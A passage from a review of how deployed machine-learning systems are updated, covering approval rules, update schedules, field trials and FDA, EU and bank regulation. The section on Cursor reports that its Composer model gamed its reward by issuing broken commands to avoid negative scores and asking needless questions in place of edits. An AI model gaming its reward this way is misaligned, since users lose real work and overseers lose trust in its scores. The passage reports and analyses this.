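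In Feng's simulations of two changing populations and two stable ones, it did much better than that limit. Repeated testing against the cost of abstaining did well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted after each approval. A method designed for hostile changes showed the opposite pattern. Learning to approve, which chose among 12 gates, matched or beat the best fixed gate in all four settings.

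Feng also tried it on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. The model predicted death in hospital, and a new version was available every quarter. Leaving the first version in place raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every new version gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and learning to approve gave about 0.08. Drift in these records was slow, partly because the hospital had shifted the dates at random to protect patients' privacy. Feng therefore added a test on a decade of Yelp reviews, where the model predicted a reviewer's star rating from the text. Repeated testing did best on the reviews, and learning to approve was almost as good.

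The method needs a representative sample of cases with known outcomes in every period. The benefits office's 50 random reviews a month would be such a sample, though it would arrive three months late. The method also tracks only one measure, so it could miss a loss of sensitivity offset by a gain in specificity. Its protection depends on δ staying fixed, which is unrealistic if all abstentions go to the same small team.

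### Choosing update dates in advance

An operator can also limit risk by updating less often. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies how to choose update dates before training the future versions. The practical motive is that a manufacturer may have to describe its updates to the FDA in advance.

Zhou and colleagues call an update unsafe if the new version has a lower average value than the one it replaces. They look for the schedule with the highest expected value over the whole period while limiting the expected number of unsafe updates. Unlike an acceptability test, this definition uses a single measure and no margin, so even a small loss makes an update unsafe.

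Each schedule corresponds to a path through a graph. Each point is a date on which a new version becomes available, and an arrow from date i to date j means keeping version i until j and then switching to version j. Each arrow has a reward, which is the expected value of version i over that time, and a penalty, which is the probability that version j is worse. If versions improve on average, the newest version is the best choice at any update, so a path fully describes a schedule.

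Suppose a team trains a version in each of four months, with expected accuracies of 0.60, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72. From the first version, the risk of a harmful switch is 15% in month 2, 6% in month 3 and 3% in month 4. The risk is 20% for a switch from version 2 to version 3, 10% from 2 to 4, and 30% from 3 to 4. Five of the eight possible schedules are:

| Months with an update | Average accuracy | Expected harmful updates |
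|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.630 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.06 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.660 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.670 | 0.65 |

With a budget of 0.10, the best schedule is a single update in month 3. With 0.25, it is to update in months 2 and 4 instead, so a larger budget can move updates as well as add them. With 46 dates, there are about 35 trillion schedules. Zhou and colleagues avoid listing them all by working forward through the graph and recording only the best path to each date for each amount of budget used.

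Waiting reduces the risk of an update because expected improvement grows faster than noise. In their model, after h periods the expected improvement is proportional to h, while the typical random error is proportional to √h. The probability of a harmful update is then

Φ(−(μ/σ) × √h),

where μ is the average improvement per period, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If μ/σ is 0.5, the risk is 31% after one period, 16% after four and 2.3% after 16. If μ/σ is only 0.25, it takes 64 periods to reach 2.3%. Halving the ratio of improvement to noise therefore makes the wait four times as long.

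Over 500 periods with μ/σ = 0.5, cutting the budget for harmful updates by 90% reduces the number of updates by only about 40%. A budget of 0.5 harmful updates allows about 28 updates, roughly one every 18 periods, and a budget of 0.05 allows about 17, roughly one every 30 periods.

In a simulation with clear improvement and a budget of 0.01, the chosen schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. Zhou and colleagues then used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin or no aspirin. They wanted to learn which patients should get aspirin so that as many as possible would be alive and independent after six months.

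Zhou and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 19,285 usable records to measure the value of each version of the treatment rule. From the rest they drew 500 random sequences of patients. On each sequence they trained 46 versions, the first on 4,000 records and each later one on 250 more than the one before. Updating at every opportunity led to an estimated 22.5 harmful updates out of 45, so each update was as likely to make the rule worse as to improve it. The smallest budget that allowed any worthwhile update was 0.43, so a hospital with a budget of 0.1 would have kept the first version throughout.

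Zhou and colleagues' schedules did at least as well as those from three simpler rules at every budget, but this is weak evidence for their method. The simpler rules draw on the same set of schedules, and Zhou and colleagues used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to score them, so their method was very unlikely to score worse. The patients were also in shuffled order, which removes any drift in the trial.

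The method assumes that the choice of which version to use does not affect the data used to train later versions. That is reasonable when replaying a finished trial, but not in a benefits office or hospital where the system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. There, the calculated risk of the next update would be wrong even if the team had estimated it perfectly from past data.

The budget also counts harmful updates without measuring the harm, so a drop of 0.1 points uses as much of it as a drop of 20 points. An operator would still need staged release and rollback to limit the damage from a bad version, and could test each version on its scheduled date before deciding whether to release it.

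### Certifying a region of parameters

An operator can limit in advance what training can produce, instead of testing a finished version. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of parameter values in which every model meets a performance requirement on the original task. If training moves the model outside the region, the software moves it back to a nearby point inside. The guarantee therefore holds for any new training data and any training method, even if someone chose the data to cause harm.

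In the simplest version, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Suppose a model scores a claim as

score = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2

and flags it if the score is above zero. The claim contains an error, so flagging it is correct. If w₁ can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from −0.4 to −0.3, the lowest possible score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Every model in the box flags the claim. If w₂ could go down to −0.5, the lowest score would be −0.1, and the claim would count as a possible mistake. Repeating this for many test cases gives an accuracy that no model in the box can fall below on those cases. The software then searches for a large box that keeps this figure above the requirement.

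A sample of test cases can be unusually easy, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a correction for chance. With 1,000 independent cases, a team that wants 95% confidence in a true accuracy of 90% needs a worst-case accuracy of about 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 cases, it needs about 91.2%.

A fixed requirement also limits bio-creep. The model stays inside the certified region after any number of updates, so its accuracy on the original task never falls below the floor. But a model that starts at 95% with a floor of 90% could still lose five percentage points without breaking the guarantee. An operator that wants to protect later gains has to certify a new region after each improvement and keep the model inside all of them, which leaves less room to learn.

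The main drawback is that the model has less room to adapt. In one test on handwritten digits, a model confined to its region reached only 20% accuracy on a new pair of digits. When the researchers froze the 82.5% of parameters that mattered least for the new digits, accuracy rose to 73%. This required some data from the new task in advance, which an operator facing an unexpected change would not have.

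The calculated limits also become looser as a neural network gets deeper, because the uncertainty from each layer carries over into the next. The early layers can end up with almost no freedom to change. Results were better in the tests on hate speech, where the researchers froze the large language models and updated only a final layer. Updates sometimes lowered accuracy on the new data slightly, but the guaranteed accuracy on the original data remained high enough to be useful. Computing time is a smaller drawback. On two digit tasks, the certified method took about 43 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 for methods without a guarantee.

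The certificate applies only to the kind of data used to calculate it. Suppose the benefits office certified a region using claims from before the payroll reform. Every model in the region would keep the required accuracy on those claims. But a model that had learned the lower error rate after the reform would do worse on them, so the region might exclude it and leave the office with the outdated model.

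## Live trials and field studies of systems that learn in operation

In live use, people respond to a system's decisions, results arrive late and software breaks down. A simulation includes these problems only if its designers think of them. The four cases below come from border control, dental care, programming and petrol retail. Most involve *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The bandit algorithms described earlier are a simple form of it.

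### Choosing travellers to test for COVID-19

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it had far fewer COVID-19 tests than arriving travellers. From August to November, a system called Eva decided whom to test at the country's 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

Before arriving, travellers gave their country and region of origin, age and sex on a form. Eva sorted them into types and estimated daily how common infection was in each type. Once a week, it revised the types using recent test results. The questions on the form and the aim of finding as many infected travellers as possible stayed the same. Laboratory capacity limited the number of tests.

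Eva divided the tests between types with high estimated infection rates and types whose rates were still uncertain, which is a form of exploration.

Results took up to two days, so an algorithm could easily over-test an uncertain type. If it sends 100 tests to a type with few past results, that type looks just as uncertain the next day, and the algorithm sends another 100. Eva avoided this by counting tests in progress as if they had already reduced the uncertainty.

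Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the peak of the season. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on public infection statistics would have.

The researchers calculated these comparisons afterwards from Eva's own test results. For example, suppose two types of traveller, with 1,000 people in each, have infection rates of 2% and 0.2%. A system that gives 180 tests to the first type and 20 to the second will find about 3.6 infections. Researchers can use the observed rates to calculate that an even split would have found about 2.2. This works only if every type gets some tests, and the estimate for a type with few tests is imprecise.

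Neither comparison isolates the benefit of continued learning. A model trained on the August results and then locked might also have beaten random testing.

### Prompts to brush teeth

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and gave 79 dental patients in Los Angeles a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt to encourage good brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

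The algorithm used the time of day, the participant's brushing over the past week, the number of recent prompts, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. Its reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending prompts too often. It updated its estimates every Sunday using data from all participants.

Each participant provided data from only 140 decisions, so the researchers used one model for everyone. In a later simulation based on the trial's data, average brushing time was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models. The researchers considered sharing worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is unlikely to matter to a patient.

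The algorithm never became certain to send or withhold a prompt. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the formula that converts a prompt's estimated benefit x into a probability:

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c · exp(−bx)]^k.

The algorithm averages this over the plausible values of x. The constants b, c and k set the shape of the curve, and L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest probabilities allowed. The simulations that helped to prepare the trial, reported in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. *reBandit* (2024) describes limits of 0.2 and 0.8 for MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among young adults. MiWaves made 60 decisions per participant, so these limits imply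 an average of 12 to 48 prompts per participant.

The limits make it possible to measure the effect of a prompt. If the algorithm always sent one to people who had been brushing badly, nobody could tell how those people would have brushed without it. The limits also ensure that the algorithm keeps receiving results both with and without a prompt. But because of them, some people keep getting prompts that probably don't help them.

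The researchers fixed the algorithm's design before the trial, including its inputs, reward and update schedule. Within this design, the algorithm could update its estimates every week. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register their trials in advance. If staff had changed this design halfway through, other scientists would have struggled to work out which treatment the participants had received or to repeat the trial.

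### Faults and false patterns in the health trials

The Oralytics team also planned what the software should do if something failed:

1. Every morning, it prepared a 70-day schedule of prompts for each participant. If a phone could not fetch the latest schedule, it used the previous one.
2. If the software could not construct a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
3. If data were missing or malformed, it left them out of the weekly update.

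All three fallbacks were used. The algorithm's server was down on four days, in two incidents, affecting 23 or 24 participants each time. Their phones continued with the prompts already scheduled.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. The most serious alerts were for problems such as too many or too few prompts and probabilities outside the permitted limits. Monitoring detected neither problem in either trial. The faults it did find were mostly ordinary software errors. In Oralytics, one program did not wait long enough for another, so some participants received blank schedules. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed fraudulent participants without informing the algorithm, and one participant received the action chosen for another.

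These checks were designed to detect only some kinds of learning error. Trella and colleagues count technical failures such as malformed data as threats to learning, but not changes in the population or a lack of data. An algorithm could therefore pass the checks and still learn something false.

A learning system can mistake chance for a pattern. To test for this, Trella and colleagues simulated the Oralytics trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, assuming that prompts had no benefit in that situation. They then compared the simulated results with the real ones.

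In the evening, for participants who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit rose well above the simulated estimates, which is evidence of a real effect. In the morning, for similar participants who had received more prompts, the estimate also rose over the weeks. But the simulated estimates rose in much the same way, so the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

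Every participant in Oralytics used the learning algorithm, so the trial does not directly compare it with a fixed schedule. Researchers can still estimate the effect of sending a prompt because each decision was partly random.

The trial also shows the problem with fixing prompt times in advance. The algorithm learned whether to send a prompt, but the usual brushing times participants reported at the start determined when it arrived. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that participants had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing. The algorithm could send fewer prompts if they did not help, but it could not send them earlier.

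In a second trial, the team reversed the arrangement, so the system sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns each person's brushing times. In preliminary results for 20 participants, Gullapalli and colleagues report that the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of periods, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had reported.

This comparison may favour the learned times slightly, because a prompt that leads someone to brush soon afterwards makes its own timing look better. The measure also does not show whether people brushed for longer. In the first trial's data, learned times did worse than reported ones for a participant with a very irregular routine.

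### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains two of its models on users' responses. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor reported the figures below.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) summarises Cursor's 2025 report on Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. Tab's training method needs responses to the current version, because responses to an older version are a misleading guide to how the current one should change. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking one and a half to two hours to release each one and collect the data for the next.

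Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. For example, a programmer who previously saw 100 suggestions and accepted 25 would now see 79 and still accept about 25.

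Cursor reported producing a new version of Composer every five hours, using billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions. It chose real users over simulated ones because a model of user behavior introduces its own errors. The programming news site daily.dev gives the reported gains for Composer 1.5: its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

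Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It sometimes issued broken commands to avoid a negative score, or asked unnecessary questions instead of making an edit. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −2 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. If the user would keep an edit 60% of the time, its average score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so training would favour asking a question even when the request was clear.

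Cursor requires each new version to pass quality checks, including the company's own benchmark, before release, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news item about the company's March post. At one version every five hours, the company tests 20 versions in about four days, so errors that are rare in any one test can add up quickly.

Cursor keeps its models fixed between releases and retrains them in very frequent batches rather than updating them after each response. Even this is unusual as of 2026. Behdin and colleagues write that most providers of large language models train on static datasets and release new models every few months. Users can influence those releases too, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but the effect takes much longer to appear.

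### Petrol prices in Germany

Petrol stations and their customers have opposing interests in the price, whereas in the cases so far the system's owner and the people it dealt with wanted broadly the same thing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

German stations must report every price change to a public authority, but not how they set prices. The researchers therefore had to infer which stations used the software. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time. They could not observe what the software learned, how often it updated or which limits the owners had set.

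On average, adoption raised the margin between a station's price and its wholesale cost, but not for stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. An earlier 2020 version of the study estimated the increase at 28% in areas with two stations. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

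This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors and stations whose rivals had not adopted it should also have gained. The earlier version also found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay would fit software gradually learning that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, but the data do not show what happened inside the programs.

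The main reasons for caution are that the inferred adoption dates could be wrong and that stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway. To address the second problem, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand, which is more likely to reflect a decision at headquarters than local conditions. This makes a causal effect more plausible, though less certain than if stations had received the software at random.

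### The argument against fixed policies

Behdin and colleagues argue that many systems should keep learning after release, and that a fixed policy is not the safer choice. Their argument has five steps:

1. The world is too complex for most systems to find the best policy before release.
2. Conditions keep changing after release. The system's own actions change them, outside events change them, people revise their goals, and new situations arise.
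3. Many systems still receive a reward signal that shows how well they are doing.
4. In these conditions the best learner never stops learning, so a system that stops gives up some performance.
5. A fixed policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry safety risks.

They accept that some systems don't need to keep learning, such as a program that has already solved draughts. They also restrict the argument to systems with a reward signal that operators can trust.

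The four cases mostly support the first two steps. Infection rates abroad changed during the Greek summer, brushing routines varied, and petrol stations responded to one another's prices. But not all the late prompts in Oralytics resulted from change. Some participants consistently brushed at different times from those they had reported, so a better-informed fixed schedule could have helped them.

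The third step is harder to satisfy. A signal can be accurate and still omit something important.

| System | What it learned from | Delay | What the signal omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Test results | Up to two days | Infections among untested travellers |
| Oralytics | Brushing, minus a penalty for frequent prompts | Up to a week before an update | Later dental disease |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | Hours | Faults that users notice later |
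| Petrol software | Probably sales and profits | Unknown | The cost to drivers |

Eva comes closest to meeting the condition, because a test result measures almost exactly what officials wanted to know. Composer's signal was available within hours, but the model learned to raise its score without doing better work. In the petrol case, profit may be an entirely reliable signal for the station's owner, but a system that learns from it successfully can still harm customers. An operator therefore has to check both whether a signal is reliable and whose interests it reflects.

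The fourth step concerns the best possible learner, but an operator has to decide about the learner it has. Zou and Donz's replay of software jobs, described earlier, met the first three conditions reasonably well, yet online updates made the language model's predictions worse. Behdin and colleagues give a simulated example in which a fixed policy fails to control a pendulum as its joint rusts, while a continual learner still controls it. This example shows that continued learning can help, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

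The strongest live evidence for systems that learn in operation comes from Lyft, a ride-hailing company. In 2021, it introduced a system that updated how it matched drivers with passengers based on the results of earlier matches. Lyft tested the system with switchback experiments, which alternate between two methods over time. This design suits ride-hailing because sending a driver to one passenger affects which drivers are available for others. Lyft reported shorter waits for passengers and more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

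The last step does not establish that a learner is safer than a fixed policy that staff monitor and retrain. Behdin and colleagues reply that people then decide when and how the system improves, which limits it to what they know. This reliance on people reduces performance, but it can improve safety if staff notice harm that the reward signal omits.

The two health trials also relied on fixed behaviour when learning failed. Oralytics used an old schedule or a fixed probability, and MiWaves kept its previous rules when an update crashed. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy and monitoring the learner continuously. The German petrol study supports caution for another reason, which is that in areas with two stations, margins did not rise if one station kept its old way of setting prices.

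### Slow and disputed outcomes

The German study also shows how a short trial could miss a harm. If a competition authority had let one station in each area use the software for three months, it would have found no increase in margins. Margins rose only where all local stations had adopted the software, and in the earlier version of the study the rise took about a year to begin. The authority would have needed to test whole areas for much longer.

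A 70-day trial of toothbrushing can measure whether someone brushes better after a prompt, but it is too short to show whether they start to ignore prompts after a year or get fewer cavities. Composer's users can quickly reject an edit that does not work, but they may take months to discover a security flaw in one that does. At one version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 430 versions in three months, and by then it could be difficult to tell which change in training had caused the flaw.

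In a benefits office, people may also disagree about what the correct result was. An officer can record an overpayment, the household can appeal, and a tribunal can overturn the decision months later. A system that learns from the officer's finding at once may repeat the error in many other cases before the tribunal rules, but waiting for the ruling makes learning much slower. None of the four cases tested a learning system under these conditions.

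## Regulatory records of permitted changes

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US regulators assess a medical device at a point in time and assume that it will stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to change the device significantly generally has to make a new submission. Regulatory records can show which changes the law allows and how many manufacturers have permission to make them, but they contain much less about whether the changed devices worked better.

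The FDA usually takes months to review a new submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that devices authorised in 2024 took a median of 151 days through the most common route, the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, took a median of 372 days. A manufacturer that retrained its model every quarter and made a 510(k) submission each time would usually have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

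### Predetermined change control plans

In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition under the same title in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose a different approach that satisfies the law. Both editions recommend that a plan have three parts.

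The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. In the 2024 edition, the FDA gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Other changes that may be suitable include accepting images from a new make of scanner, adding an input such as age, or improving performance for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

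The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. It includes the acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer cannot choose them after seeing the test results. For the monitor, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set non-inferiority margin of the original device's. Comparing each version with the original limits bio-creep. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will watch for harm after a release and whether they have criteria for rolling it back.

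The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

The manufacturer must also state in the description whether each change is automatic or manual. In an automatic change, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, software installs the new version without human review. The FDA is willing to consider plans that include automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. These limits could resemble the fixed ones in the benefits office example.

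A change can also be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (adapted to one hospital or patient). A plan for local changes has to state which local conditions justify them. Local changes can suit a hospital's patients better, but they are harder to test. A manufacturer that adapts a device separately for 50 hospitals must check 50 versions, each with far fewer patients than a shared version would have.

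### What still needs a new submission

The manufacturer has to ask whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol. If the answer to either question is no, a significant change will probably need a new submission. The August 2025 edition also covers this point, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The 2024 edition illustrates it with hypothetical devices, including these three:

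| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim that it can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

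During retraining, the monitor unexpectedly gains the ability to predict instability without losing sensitivity. This ability could be valuable, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the planned change stays the same, and the manufacturer needs a new submission only because it could not carry out the agreed test.

The FDA says that deviating from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which are legal grounds for seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a submission. But a manufacturer does not break the plan by never making a planned change, so a device with a plan can still become out of date.

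Under the 2022 law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a product by comparing it with a device that has a plan must use the version of that device the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer can use a version changed under the plan only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they turn to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

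The first version used only the scan. The second combines the original model with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version alone.

The plan required the second version to have a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same minimum standards as the first version. The second version also had to be non-inferior to the first on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the original authorisation. None of these patients were in the training data, and 83 had the disease.

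| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed because the data ruled out a loss of 10 points on either measure, but the data do not show that it is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the counts imply that the second version was right about eight of them and the first about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The extra inputs also did not help detect mild disease, since both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function.

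The margin was wide for a test that detects 41% of cases. An update that detects 32% would be acceptable, given enough data to rule out a larger loss. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's performance, so the imprecision of the original study made it easier for the update to pass.

Testing both versions on the same 300 patients made the comparison more precise. But the patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not show how either version performs on more recent patients. If IMVARIA tested many future versions on the same patients, it could also select one that happened to suit those 300 people. Feng and colleagues' approval rules avoid this risk by requiring new data for each proposal.

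### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have followed IMVARIA's example. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

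Dabek and colleagues also checked whether public documents mentioned four elements of each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the manufacturer would notify users. All four appeared for 72% of the plans. Of the manufacturers with a notification plan, 70% would change the labelling or instructions, and only 30% would contact users directly. Without direct contact, a doctor might have to read the new instructions to find out that the device had changed.

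Almarie and colleagues found a much higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans in 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The different periods cannot easily explain the gap. If both teams had counted in the same way, only 15 of the 626 devices from 2023 and 2025 (2.4%) would have had plans, even though the FDA issued its final guidance at the end of 2024.

The device counts are also inconsistent. Almarie and colleagues describe 2024 as a record year, yet the counts imply that the other two years averaged 313 devices each. The teams may have used different versions of the FDA's list, which Almarie and colleagues accessed in May 2025, or different rules for what counted as a device or a plan. Both teams found that most devices had no plan, but their percentages do not form a trend.

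The reasons for low uptake are mostly conjecture. Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. Dabek and colleagues write of "unidentified barriers", and note that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans. Some manufacturers may not intend to make significant changes, or may not know early enough what their next change will be. The FDA can authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws a deficient plan, so some devices authorised without a plan may have been submitted with one. Surveys of manufacturers, including those that considered a plan and decided against it, could help distinguish between these explanations.

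Neither count shows how many manufacturers have used their plans or whether patients benefited. The FDA's database of adverse events would not settle the second question either. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so it can go unrecorded even if it affects many patients.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

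Article 43(4) has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. In the benefits office, daily changes to the weights could qualify for this exception if the first assessment covered them and their limits. If the office later used the same scores to decide who should lose their benefits, the system would have a new purpose and need a new assessment.

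A plan for changes under the EU's AI Act resembles an FDA plan, but an outside body does not always review it first. For many high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, providers assess their own systems. Medical devices that come under the high-risk rules through EU product law already need a third-party assessment, and their manufacturers must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues write that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear and that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent to the FDA's plans. A manufacturer could therefore plan a change under the AI Act and still be unsure whether device law requires a new review.

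Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. The benefits office could use random reviews for this, though the Act does not prescribe a method. The wording leaves some doubt about whether yearly batch retraining is covered.

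A system can also change without any action by the organisation that uses it. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, give the example of a medical product built on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains its model, the product may start to behave differently. The product's maker cannot plan for such changes unless the supplier agrees to announce them, so Khan and Saeed recommend that the purchase contract set out access to the supplier's documentation.

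Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as decisions on public benefits, and the later one to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how authorities apply these provisions to changing systems.

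### US bank guidance

US bank regulators took a different approach in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, banks were responsible for checking their own models, using staff with enough independence and authority to challenge the developers, and supervisors could examine how well they did it. Banks did not have to list future changes or ask a regulator to approve them.

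The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate a model before using it and again after any material change. It said they should also review each model at least once a year and log changes to its code. When a bank adjusted a model, it should compare the forecasts of the old and new versions with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, the developers should consider further changes before replacing the old one.

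For example, a bank's model might predict 300 defaults among 10,000 loans, and an adjusted version might predict 380. If 390 borrowers default, the adjusted version predicted the number of defaults more accurately, whether or not anyone foresaw the change in borrowers' circumstances. But the bank can compare them only once the loans have matured.

The guidance also called for a bank to consider revising its model if loan officers often overrode the model's results, or if their overrides consistently improved on them. This approach can handle a wider range of changes than an FDA plan, but it depends more on the bank's willingness to act on its validators' findings.

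### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection to change control plans is that they permit only what the manufacturer foresaw, while the changes that do the most damage are often unforeseen. No manufacturer writing a plan in 2018 would have listed a pandemic that kept healthier patients away from hospital. Supporters can reply that unforeseen changes are the ones a regulator should review, because nobody has yet thought through their risks.

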